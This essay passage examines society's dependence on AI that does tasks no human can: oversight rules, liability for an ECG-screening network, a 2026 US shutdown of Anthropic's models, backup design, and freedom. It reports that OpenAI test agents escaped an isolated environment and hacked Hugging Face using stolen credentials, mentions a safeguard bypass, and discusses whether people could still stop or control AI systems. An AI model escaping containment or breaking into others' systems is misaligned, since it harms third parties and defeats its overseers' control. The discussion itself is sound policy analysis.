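Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems, which include many medical devices, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 applies these rules to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028. Either way, Article 14 does not yet bind the maker of the hospital's network in December 2026.

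A doctor who cannot do the network's task could meet most of the requirements, at least in part:

| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | Whether a doctor could do it with the ECG network |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | They can learn its error rate and notice a loose electrode, but cannot spot a single missed heart |
| Stay aware of automation bias | They can be aware of it, but have no reading of their own to compare with the network's |
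| Interpret the output correctly | Yes, if they know that an all-clear leaves a risk of about 1 in 280 |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Yes, but they need a reason such as symptoms or an ultrasound scan |
| Stop the system | Yes, if the hospital can go back to scanning everyone |

The article requires these abilities only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and it does not require overseers to be able to do the task themselves. A hospital could therefore comply with it and still miss the woman. This may not be a defect in the law, since a stricter rule would ban the network and leave many patients worse off. But a patient who hears that a doctor "oversees" the network may think the doctor checks its answers.

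The Act's most demanding oversight rule covers a task that people can do. When a system identifies someone remotely, for example by recognising their face, at least two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. People can make that check by comparing the face with a photograph. A similar check would not have helped with the woman's ECG, because it looked normal and two cardiologists would both have agreed that she was healthy.

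Mitchell and colleagues object that rules of this kind list what overseers should be able to do but barely address whether they realistically can. Ben Green (not Brian Patrick Green) had already made a fuller case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. He argues that such policies can make matters worse, because they give officials and the public false confidence in bad algorithms and let the people who chose those algorithms shift the blame to frontline staff.

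Green would instead require an agency to justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to explain why the algorithm is suitable for the decision and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public could then review and reject the plan. This proposal suits capability dependence well because the hospital's managers can defend their choice with evidence from ultrasound scans, whereas no doctor can defend the network's reading of a single ECG. But public review would take time, and patients might die before a useful system was approved.

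### Suing the maker

The woman's family may care more about compensation than oversight. To win a negligence case, they would usually have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care. Under product liability law, even a careful maker has to pay for harm caused by a defective product. But the family would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, which is very hard if nobody can explain how the product works.

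The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) makes this easier by confirming that software, including AI, counts as a product. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If the maker sold the network to the hospital earlier, the family would have to rely on national laws based on a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product.

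Under the new rules, the case might go as follows.

1. The family presents enough evidence to make its claim plausible. The court can then order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the maker refuses, the court must presume that the network was defective.
2. The family argues that, even with this evidence, technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, or to prove that it caused the death. They do not have to explain how the network works.
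3. The family shows that a defect, or the causal link, is at least likely. The court then presumes whichever of these they could not prove.
4. The maker can try to rebut the presumption. For example, it might show that the woman's ECG came from a faulty machine at the hospital.

This should help the family if the network had a hidden fault, such as doing badly on patients with diabetes, but much less if it worked as the maker had promised. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The maker could argue that nobody should expect the network to find every weak heart when its instructions give a miss rate of one in seven. A court might agree, and the family would then have no claim against the maker.

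In most countries the maker can also escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would probably fail here, even though no human understands the task, because comparing the network's answers with ultrasound scans would have revealed a high error rate. It would be more likely to succeed for systems whose answers nobody can check.

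The directive does not generally cover the hospital's own decisions, so the family would have to sue the hospital for negligence under national law. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025. Some lawyers favour funds that compensate victims regardless of who was at fault. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that deciding who pays is only part of the problem, since a rich company may find it cheaper to pay for harm than to prevent it.

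### California's case against OpenAI

A lawsuit in California shows how a company might be held liable for AI behaviour that nobody specifically predicted. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from what was meant to be an isolated environment and broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI.

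The lawsuit does not depend on OpenAI having known that its agents would attack Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. According to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the lawsuit supports this claim by alleging that OpenAI had warned about AI-driven cyberattacks for almost ten years, and that it tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it knew to be flawed. The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI removed protections during testing that it included in its public models, and missed obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI told Bonta's office, according to the lawsuit, that it had lost control of its agents in tests more than 80 times.

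If these claims are true, they are a good answer to Matthias. OpenAI may not have been able to predict this attack, but it could have predicted that its agents would break into something and delayed the tests until it had better safeguards.

Bonta is suing OpenAI under California's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which is conduct that harms or endangers the public. He wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that he also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. The court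 has not yet decided the case.

OpenAI's reply may not help it much. If every laboratory has found the same problem, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that the problem was unforeseeable. But a company can foresee a harm and still be justified in taking the risk, as hospitals are when they offer surgery, so a court may also have to consider whether OpenAI took reasonable precautions.

The hospital could foresee its network's failures even more precisely, since it could estimate how many weak hearts the network would miss each year. It may still have a better defence than OpenAI, because the patients who bore the risk of its policy could also benefit from shorter waits for a scan. The hospital could also have asked for their consent, whereas Hugging Face had no say in OpenAI's tests.

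## What happens when the AI fails or is withdrawn?

A hospital that lets a neural network choose which patients to scan could suddenly lose the network if the software broke, the maker went bankrupt, or a government ordered the maker to switch it off. The amount of harm would depend largely on what the hospital had changed since it started using the network.

### How an extra ability becomes a need

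People who adopt an AI that does something new and soon lose it are back where they were. The hospital in the earlier example used to scan all 1,000 of its older patients with diabetes each year, and soon after buying the network it could easily have done so again. But it now does only 157 of those scans, and it may let staff go and sell the spare machines. If it then loses the network, it will have room for only 157 of the 1,000 scans it needs, and its patients will be worse off than if it had never bought the network.

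Astronomers designed the Rubin Observatory on the assumption that software would sort its ten million alerts a night. If that software failed, they could not go back to working as they did on smaller surveys, because the telescope would still produce far more alerts than they could look at.

People may also start to collect records that only a machine can read. The hospital might keep only patients' ECGs and stop asking about breathlessness, because the network does not use the answer. Without the network, the hospital's doctors would have thousands of ECGs that look normal to them, and no notes on the symptoms that could have helped them.

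People who have never used an AI can come to need it because their rivals use it. Suppose a company finds and fixes each new flaw in its software within 30 days of the flaw appearing, while attackers take 90 days to find it. If the attackers then get an AI that finds it in three days, they have 27 days to use each flaw before it is fixed. The company can no longer safely go without AI, even though it is as good at security as before.

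### AI in software security

Something similar is happening in software security. Attackers and defenders look for the same mistakes in programs, and AI now finds a great many of them. In spring 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 partners a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to search their own software. According to Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

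People could probably have found any one of these flaws. The flaws the model found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Anthropic itself claims that the model can outdo all but the most skilled people. Defenders depend on AI mainly because there is too much code for so few people to check.

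But people still have to check and fix what the AI finds. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models find in open-source software (code that anyone may read and reuse, often maintained by volunteers). By 2 November the models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, about one in six, and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, more than half of them without that outside review. It knew of fixes for 629 of the reported flaws, or about 12%.

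The true share is probably higher, since maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and many had received their reports only recently. But there is still a backlog, and some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design fixes.

In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had a fix, that something about the data was "fishy", and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. Anthropic has since published details of some flaws. For others, it publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding, which outsiders can later use to confirm that nobody changed the details. This is a reasonable compromise, because publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers.

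If people are too slow to fix the flaws, AI could also write the fixes. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many partners already use Mythos Preview to do this. Companies also used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code, where they did not have to wait for a volunteer.

There is less evidence on how often such fixes fail. In August 2025 the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated security systems. The systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43, leaving about one in five unfixed. AI has improved a great deal since then. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports an 87% success rate for AI tools at finding and fixing flaws, but does not define success.

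*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin et al., 2011) found that at least 15% to 24% of the fixes it sampled, which people had written for large operating systems, were wrong, so an AI that fails one time in ten might be an improvement. The danger is that a fix can look right but leave the flaw in place, and the owner then stops worrying about it. If AI had written a fix for each of the 5,087 reported flaws and one in 20 was wrong in this way, about 250 programs or parts of programs would be open to attack while their owners thought them safe.

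### The withdrawal of June 2026

Someone else may also decide whether defenders get the AI they need to keep up. Anthropic announced its Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because attackers could have used it too. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names 11 other organisations that would use the model for defence, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 others also got access.

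The European Union's institutions did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos model. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported on 12 May that the European Commission had been asking for access for weeks and had met the company four or five times. OpenAI had just given EU authorities its own cybersecurity model. The White House opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds.

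Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, argued in an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA that Anthropic's decision to leave Europe out was rational. Releasing the model on the European market could have brought it under the EU's AI Act and exposed Anthropic to large fines. Europe also had no testing body that companies and security agencies trusted with such a model, while Britain had its AI Security Institute. These motives are plausible, but Ilves inferred them, and Anthropic had not given them as its reasons.

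The EU's position then improved. In late May, Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, access. On 2 June, it announced that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join the project.

On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two versions. The public got Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against misuse, and a small number of trusted partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards.

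Three days later, the US government sent Anthropic an order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes it as an export control that barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models remained available.

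The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic complied but disagreed. It called the bypass narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence.

Governments had cut people off from software before. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order, according to the French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But the US order restricting access to Anthropic's models was, by several accounts, the first export control aimed at particular AI models, as The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* noted.

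### What users lost, and how they got it back

The British member of parliament Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. Nolan (2026) reported his statement, and alarm among politicians across Europe, in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Sandra Wachter, a professor at Oxford, said that everyone had known about the dependence on US technology but had "never quite felt" what it meant.

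The immediate damage was probably small, though. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, which was too short a time for any hospital to let staff go or reorganise its work around it. Customers could also go back to the Claude models they had used the week before. A shutdown after three years would have been much harder to cope with.

Defenders outside the United States had the best reason to complain about the order. A writer for IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, pointed out that it restricted people by nationality rather than by the threat they posed. It shut out a French or British expert protecting a power grid but not an American criminal. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts from the United States and allied countries signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

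Anthropic spent the next two weeks working with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests, and this stopped the reported bypass more than 99% of the time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

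The restored model was slightly less useful. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during ordinary programming and pass them to an older model.

ENISA waited longer for access. On 25 June, The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that the EU was now negotiating with the White House. In July, Bertuzzi's *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) reported that ENISA had limited access to Mythos, but this seems to have been premature. The Commission had said on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 only in September, and by then there was a newer version that it did not have.

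The US order cannot explain all of this delay, since it lasted less than three weeks. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also describes months of argument over what kind of access ENISA should have. OpenAI provided access much faster. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had it within about a week, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. An organisation can therefore go without an AI for months because of slow contract negotiations as well as a sudden order.

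### Was the lost ability unique?

If another model could do the same work, users lost very little in those 19 days. Anthropic tested several less capable models on the flaws in Amazon's report and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could also identify them. Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

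Anthropic stood to benefit from this result because it wanted the government to lift the order. The test also covered only the flaws in one report. Anthropic described those flaws as fairly simple, so the test doesn't show how the models compare on difficult ones. In the same post, Anthropic called Mythos 5 more effective at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. That claim and the test result could both be true if the bypass gave access only to routine work.

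Schneier flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, but gave no evidence in that post. Some evidence suggests that it was better. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and that the security company XBOW had found it a significant step up from all existing models. The Firefox results also suggest that Mythos was better, though Mozilla searched a different version of the browser each time and may have searched harder the second time.

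Mythos therefore probably had a lead in the spring of 2026, but Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as good within 6 to 12 months. The German Marshall Fund adds that Chinese models could reportedly already do most of what Fable 5 did.

The value of a slightly better model depends on who else has it. Suppose the second-best model finds 80 of every 100 flaws that the best one finds. A company that switches to it misses 20, which may not matter much if attackers also have only the second-best model. If attackers have the best one, they can find the 20 flaws that the company misses. The June order took Fable 5 away from everybody, so attackers had no such advantage from it. But only defenders had been given Mythos 5, and they lost it while attackers kept whatever they already had.

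### Aircraft that cannot fly without computers

Aircraft engineers have faced a more extreme version of this problem since the 1970s. An ordinary aircraft tends to settle back into steady flight after a gust. Fighter designers sometimes give up this stability to make the aircraft more agile, and use computers to correct its movements constantly. In the X-29, an experimental American aircraft that first flew in 1984, an uncorrected disturbance could double in size in about 0.15 seconds.

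The X-29 aircraft's computers adjusted its controls up to 40 times a second. Without these corrections, a disturbance to its flight would grow to 2.5 times its original size in about a fifth of a second, the time a pilot needs to react. After one second it would be about 100 times as large, and the aircraft would have gone out of control long before that. No amount of practice would let a pilot make these corrections, so pilots depended completely on the computers, though these were not AI.

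The engineers built in redundancy, which means more equipment than the task needs. The X-29 had three digital computers, each with an analogue computer, an older type, as its backup. If one digital computer failed, the other two carried on, and if two failed, the aircraft switched to the analogue computers.

Redundancy works extremely well when failures are independent. Suppose each of three computers fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that all three fail in the same hour is then

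$$\left(\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

or one in a trillion. Now suppose that one failure in 100 has a cause that stops all three computers together, such as a mistake in software that they share. The chance of losing all three in a given hour rises to about one in a million, which is a million times higher.

Civil aviation regulators want a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, and they do not allow designs in which any single failure could destroy the aircraft. A mistake shared by all the flight-control computers would break both rules, so designers make the computers different from one another. The Airbus A320, an airliner whose pilots normally steer through computers, has two types of flight-control computer from different manufacturers, with different processors and separately written software.

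Extra computers do not help if they all run the same flawed software. Sweden's Gripen fighter, which is also unstable, crashed in 1989 and again in 1993 because its control software and the pilot's movements together made the aircraft swing more and more wildly. The computers were working, and the engineers had to redesign the software.

Hospitals and companies could copy much of this. They could look for causes that would disable their AI and its backup at the same time, and choose a backup of a different design. Certification is harder to copy. Engineers can write equations for how an aircraft moves and check what the computers will do, whereas people mostly have to judge a neural network by testing it. Showing by tests alone that a network meets the airliner standard would take about 340,000 years of testing without a failure.

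An aircraft also carries its own computers, so nobody can cut the pilot off from them in mid-flight, whereas most users of Fable 5 sent their requests to computers that belonged to someone else.

### A second supplier

The most obvious fallback is a second supplier. If an AI service is down 1% of the time, its users are without it for about 88 hours a year. If a second service is also down 1% of the time, and the two fail independently, both will be down at the same time only 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year.

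Real suppliers share some causes of failure. Let $p$ be the share of time that each supplier is down, and $c$ the share of that downtime that comes from a cause that stops both. The share of time when neither is available is then roughly

$$cp + \big((1-c)\,p\big)^2$$

Two AI suppliers can be down at the same time because of a shared cause or because separate problems happen to overlap. If each supplier is down 1% of the time and half of that downtime has a shared cause, both are down 0.5% of the time from shared causes and 0.0025% from overlapping problems, or about 44 hours a year in total.

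| Share of downtime with a shared cause | Both suppliers down | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01% | 0.9 |
| 1% | 0.02% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9.5 |
| 50% | 0.50% | 44 |
| All | 1% | 88 |

If each AI supplier is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, adding a second supplier cuts the downtime to 0.01%. If the two share half their failures, it only cuts the downtime to about 0.5%. Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the shared failures would stop all three at once.

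In June 2026, the shared cause of disruption was the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Washington, which had restricted Anthropic's models, had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A European company that had chosen OpenAI as its backup for Anthropic might have found the newest models of both out of reach. Buying Fable 5 through both Amazon and Google would not have helped either, since both sold the same model. The French AI and Digital Council warned that the US government could have an American service switched off even if it ran on computers in France.

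One supplier's failure can also cause another's. Suppose two services of equal size are each running at 80% of capacity. If one goes down and all its customers move to the other, demand on the second service rises to 160% of its capacity. A customer who wants a backup to work during such an outage needs a contract that reserves some capacity.

### Models that run locally

An organisation can avoid some of these risks by running a model on its own computers. Developers of open-weight models publish the numbers that make up the network, so anyone can download and keep a copy. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), an article from a Brussels think tank, treats this as a problem for regulators, because a ban cannot recall copies people already have. But a hospital can also keep such a copy as a fallback.

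The best open models are less capable than the best closed ones, and CEPS puts the gap at about six months. Open models may still be good enough for most work, but the gap can matter in security, where rivals may have something better. CEPS also warns that Chinese open models, which are among the strongest, tend to have weaker safeguards. Running a large model requires expensive hardware and someone who knows how to do it.

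A specialised network can be much easier to keep. One that reads ECGs is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so a hospital could insist on a copy that works without the maker's servers. This would protect the hospital if the maker went bankrupt. But the copy would have the same faults as the original, so it would not help if doctors discovered that the network was missing too many weak hearts.

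### A slower method

The hospital can still use ultrasound without the network, if it keeps enough machines and staff. During a 19-day shutdown like the one in June, about 52 of its 1,000 yearly patients would come in. With the network, the hospital would have scanned about eight of them. Without it, the hospital could scan all 52 or ask those without symptoms to wait three weeks, and neither would be very hard. If the network never came back, the hospital would need to do more than six times as many scans every year as it does with the network.

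The sensible amount of spare capacity is enough to get through a short failure and to start rebuilding after a long one. It also has to be in use. Having staff scan a random sample of the patients the network clears keeps them in practice and checks the network. The check matters because staff need to know when to use the fallback. An outage is obvious, but a network that has become less accurate keeps producing scores that look the same as before.

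Software has no such complete alternative, because people cannot read all the code. Anthropic's advice to companies in May included requiring more than a password to log in, choosing safer default settings and keeping full records of network activity. These measures make an attack less damaging when somebody else finds a flaw first, although they do not find flaws themselves. They work whether or not the company has access to the latest AI.

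### A planned stop

Some tasks have no slower method to fall back on, so the best option may be to stop safely. For example, a company that learns of a serious flaw in its website could take the site offline until engineers fix the flaw. It would lose some visitors for a time, but attackers could not use the flaw to break in.

Stopping does little harm in some tasks and serious harm in others. If the models that find ink in the Herculaneum scrolls failed, scholars could put the scans away until somebody repaired the models. A bank that disconnects its payment system may stop an attack, but it also prevents its customers from buying food. If all the computers fail in an unstable aircraft, the only planned way to stop is for the pilot to eject, which saves the pilot but loses the aircraft.

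People make these choices badly in a hurry, so they need to decide in advance who may order the stop and what has to continue regardless. The hospital, for example, could decide before its network ever fails that patients who are short of breath will get the first scans.

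## Does this dependence make people less free?

When an AI does something nobody could do before, people can become less free by losing the option to go without the result and still live reasonably well. They don't lose the ability to do the task themselves, since they never had it.

Suppose a river floods a plain about once every ten years, so suddenly that no human forecaster can warn anyone. Most of the town is on a hill, and only 200 people live on the plain. A flood kills about one in 100 of them, or two people. Then a company develops an AI that predicts the floods three hours ahead, and everyone on the plain has time to leave.

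At first, the town could give up the AI and be no worse off than before. But the plain has become a safe and cheap place to live, and 20 years later it has 10,000 residents.

| | People on the plain | Deaths per flood with the AI | Deaths per flood without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 200 | (no AI yet) | 2 |
| Just after it arrives | 200 | 0 | 2 |
| Twenty years later | 10,000 | 0 | 100 |

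The townspeople have not forgotten how to do anything, and none of them could ever predict a flood. When they did without predictions, each flood killed about two people, but if they did without them now, a flood would kill 100. They could move everyone back up the hill only if there were room and money to house them.

The town is still free to switch the AI off in the same sense that a robber's victim who has to choose between their money and their life is free to refuse, since nobody forbids either of them.

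Nobody decided that the town should become this dependent on AI. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that each decision to rely on AI makes acting independently slightly harder. Each family that moved to the plain made a sensible choice and made the AI only a little harder to give up, but their children were born there and did not choose to depend on it.

### Choosing ends but not means

Green would probably accept the flood warnings, as he accepts most single cases of dependence. He objects to the combined effect such cases could have. If AI did everything people cannot do and also took over what they can, people would choose only their goals and leave every means of reaching them to machines.

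Green compares this dependence to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel's story of a master and a slave, as Alexandre Kojève interpreted it. The master gives the orders, but the slave does all the work, so the master can achieve nothing without the slave. Green calls people who depend on AI in this way "enslaved masters".

The mathematician Norbert Wiener had made a similar comparison in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Slave owners want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but Wiener thought nobody could be completely both. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have controlled their less intelligent Roman owners.

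People who get what they want may still have reason to care how it happens, because having a say in the process lets them protect things they forgot to mention when they said what they wanted. Wiener illustrates this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is paying him £200.

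Green also fears that people would lose control of their goals, because AI recommendations and nudges can change what they want. A flood-warning system can hardly do this, but a chatbot that someone consults about everything might.

People who depend on AI for a task seldom give up all control over how they pursue their goals. A town council that relies on AI to predict floods can still decide how many false alarms to accept, where to build shelters and when to evacuate. Patients likewise choose between drugs and an operation, though they cannot make the drugs or operate on themselves.

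Cases of dependence that are each worthwhile alone are not necessarily bad together, but their combined effect could be worse than the separate cases suggest. When an AI fails, people fall back on other things they can do. If a town's flood-warning AI stopped working, the town could post watchmen upstream, phone the residents and send buses. But if AI also ran the phone network and drove the buses, one fault might stop everything. Each new dependence can therefore make an earlier one harder to escape, and a council that judged them one at a time would miss this.

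Even so, Green's conclusion also requires people to lose skills they already have. People who relied on AI only for tasks they could never do themselves could still cook, drive, write and teach. They would be masters who could do most of the slave's old work themselves. They would be unable to achieve anything on their own only if they had also let AI take over ordinary tasks.

### Who gains the power

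Hegel's master depends on a servant who could refuse to work. The town depends on a flood AI that cannot bargain with it, but the company that runs the AI can.

Emerson's rule is that one party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it. He defines power as the amount of resistance the stronger party could overcome. For the town, that means how much the council would put up with before it gave up the AI. When 200 people lived on the plain, a year without warnings would have led to 0.2 deaths on average. With 10,000 people there, it would lead to ten. A council that would once have given up the AI over a small price rise might now pay almost anything to keep it.

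The company can make demands that are unrelated to floods. Emerson gives the example of someone who depends on another person for love and lets that person draw him into crime. The company might similarly ask the council for cheap land or for support against a new regulation.

Dependence usually runs both ways, so Emerson measures the stronger party's advantage as the difference:

$$\text{company's advantage} = D_{\text{town}} - D_{\text{company}}$$

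Here $D_{\text{town}}$ is how much the town depends on the company, and $D_{\text{company}}$ is how much the company depends on the town. If the company serves 50 towns that all pay the same, losing one of them would cost it 2% of its income. Emerson's theory allows four ways to make the relationship more equal:

- The town comes to need the warnings less, for example by moving people off the plain.
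- The town finds another source of warnings, such as a rival company.
- The company comes to value the town more, perhaps because serving it brings prestige.
- The company loses its alternatives to the town, which would happen if all 50 towns bargained together.

Bargaining together looks especially useful when people depend on AI for tasks they cannot do themselves, because it can work even when there is only one supplier and no person can do the job. Towns that bargain as a group have more leverage because the supplier could withstand losing one of them as a customer but not all of them.

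People may also get used to being the weaker party. Emerson describes how they can change their values so that giving in hurts less, though this does not reduce the other side's power. In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) similarly predict that people who depend on AI will eventually experience their dependence as a preference. They have not yet tested this theory. If it is right, asking people whether they feel free would be a poor way to find out whether they are free.

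### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that being free means not being subject to another's arbitrary will. He considers a slave unfree even if a kind master never interferes with him, because the slave can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. On this view, a company with such power over a town makes people there unfree even if it never abuses that power.

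By this standard, the residents would live at the company's mercy if it could cut off the warnings whenever it liked, even if it never did so. Pettit counts it as interference when a pharmacist demands an extortionate price for a medicine that somebody urgently needs. Cutting off the flood warnings would be a similar case, though the company might reply that it was only refusing to provide a service.

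On Pettit's view, people can be both dependent and free, which is encouraging because they cannot end capability dependence by learning to do the task. Most households depend completely on their water company, but since 1999 the law in England and Wales has banned these companies from disconnecting homes over unpaid bills. The town could seek a similar law, sign a long contract with penalties, or buy the system and run it itself. It would still need the AI, but no one could withhold it at will.

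Governments can hold the same kind of power. When the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5, users in Chicago and Paris both lost access. Users in Paris, unlike those in Chicago, could not vote against the government that gave the order and could only hope that it would listen to foreigners. On Pettit's view, the Paris users were already unfree in this respect in May, when the model was still available, and remained so after it came back in July.

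A law that protects the town from the company also gives the government more power over both. Pettit worries about unchecked governments as much as unchecked masters, so he would want citizens to be able to contest how officials use that power.

### Could the AI itself be the master?

Emerson's theory is about people and groups, and Pettit thinks that only an agent can dominate anyone. A river can drown the residents of the plain, but in his view it can't dominate them because it has no will. The flood AI is like the river in this respect, since it produces predictions and makes no demands.

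Some other AI systems are harder to classify, because Pettit does not think that an agent has to be human. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit use a small robot that finds fallen cylinders and sets them upright to introduce the idea of an agent. The robot has a goal and some representation of its surroundings, and it acts on them to reach the goal. An AI agent that plans and carries out a week's work fits this description better than the robot does.

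The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 interfered with people who had no control over them, but Hugging Face did not depend on those agents. The worrying case would be a town that relied on such an agent for its safety and could neither check nor replace it. Pettit's idea might then apply to the AI itself. With most systems that people depend on today, the power belongs to whoever owns, supplies or regulates them.

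### Being able to stop

In 1960, Wiener doubted that an off switch would keep people in charge of a machine, because they might not know when to use it. A machine may work so fast that nobody understands what it is doing until it has finished. He compared its operators to patients with ataxia, who cannot stand, though their muscles work, because they cannot sense their body's position. In another example, a factory owner tells a machine to make as many bottles as possible, and goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped it six months earlier.

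People may also know that they should stop a machine but depend on it too much to do so. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage that predicts this. In the passage, people let machines make more and more decisions because the machines' decisions bring better results, but they never choose to hand over power, and the machines don't seize it. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and turning the machines off "would amount to suicide".

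Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs killed three people and seriously injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

The town on the plain could face both problems. It might not notice that the AI had become less accurate until a flood arrived without a warning. Even then, it might have good reason to keep the AI. If the AI now missed half of all floods, the town would lose five people in an average year with it and ten without it. The council would be right to leave the AI on while looking for something better.

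*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates the formal power to stop a system, meaning legal authority and physical access, from the practical power. The British monarchy shows how far the two can drift apart. A bill still needs the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. (Kings did not lose their power as quietly as this suggests. Parliament fought one king and beheaded him, and it replaced another.)

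According to the same analysis, people have practical power only if they can notice the harm, identify the systems causing it, and isolate those systems while essential services continue. Someone must also have the authority to act. Stopping one system may not be enough if others have already acted on its output. The analysis is conceptual and does not measure how often people lose this power. It also stresses that the loss is avoidable, because working fallbacks, retained expertise and tested procedures make stopping easier.

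It proposes asking whether people could reverse the delegation in practice. The town could partly test this by switching off the AI for a week in the dry season and seeing what else stopped working. The town could also limit how much it builds around the AI. If it allowed only 1,000 people to live on the plain, one person would die on average in a year without warnings, instead of ten. Going without the AI would then be more bearable, but 9,000 people would have to live somewhere else.

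### When institutions stop needing people

Emerson's rule can also work in people's favour, because the institutions they depend on usually depend on them too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could end institutions' dependence on people, and that humanity could lose control of its future without any AI trying to take control.

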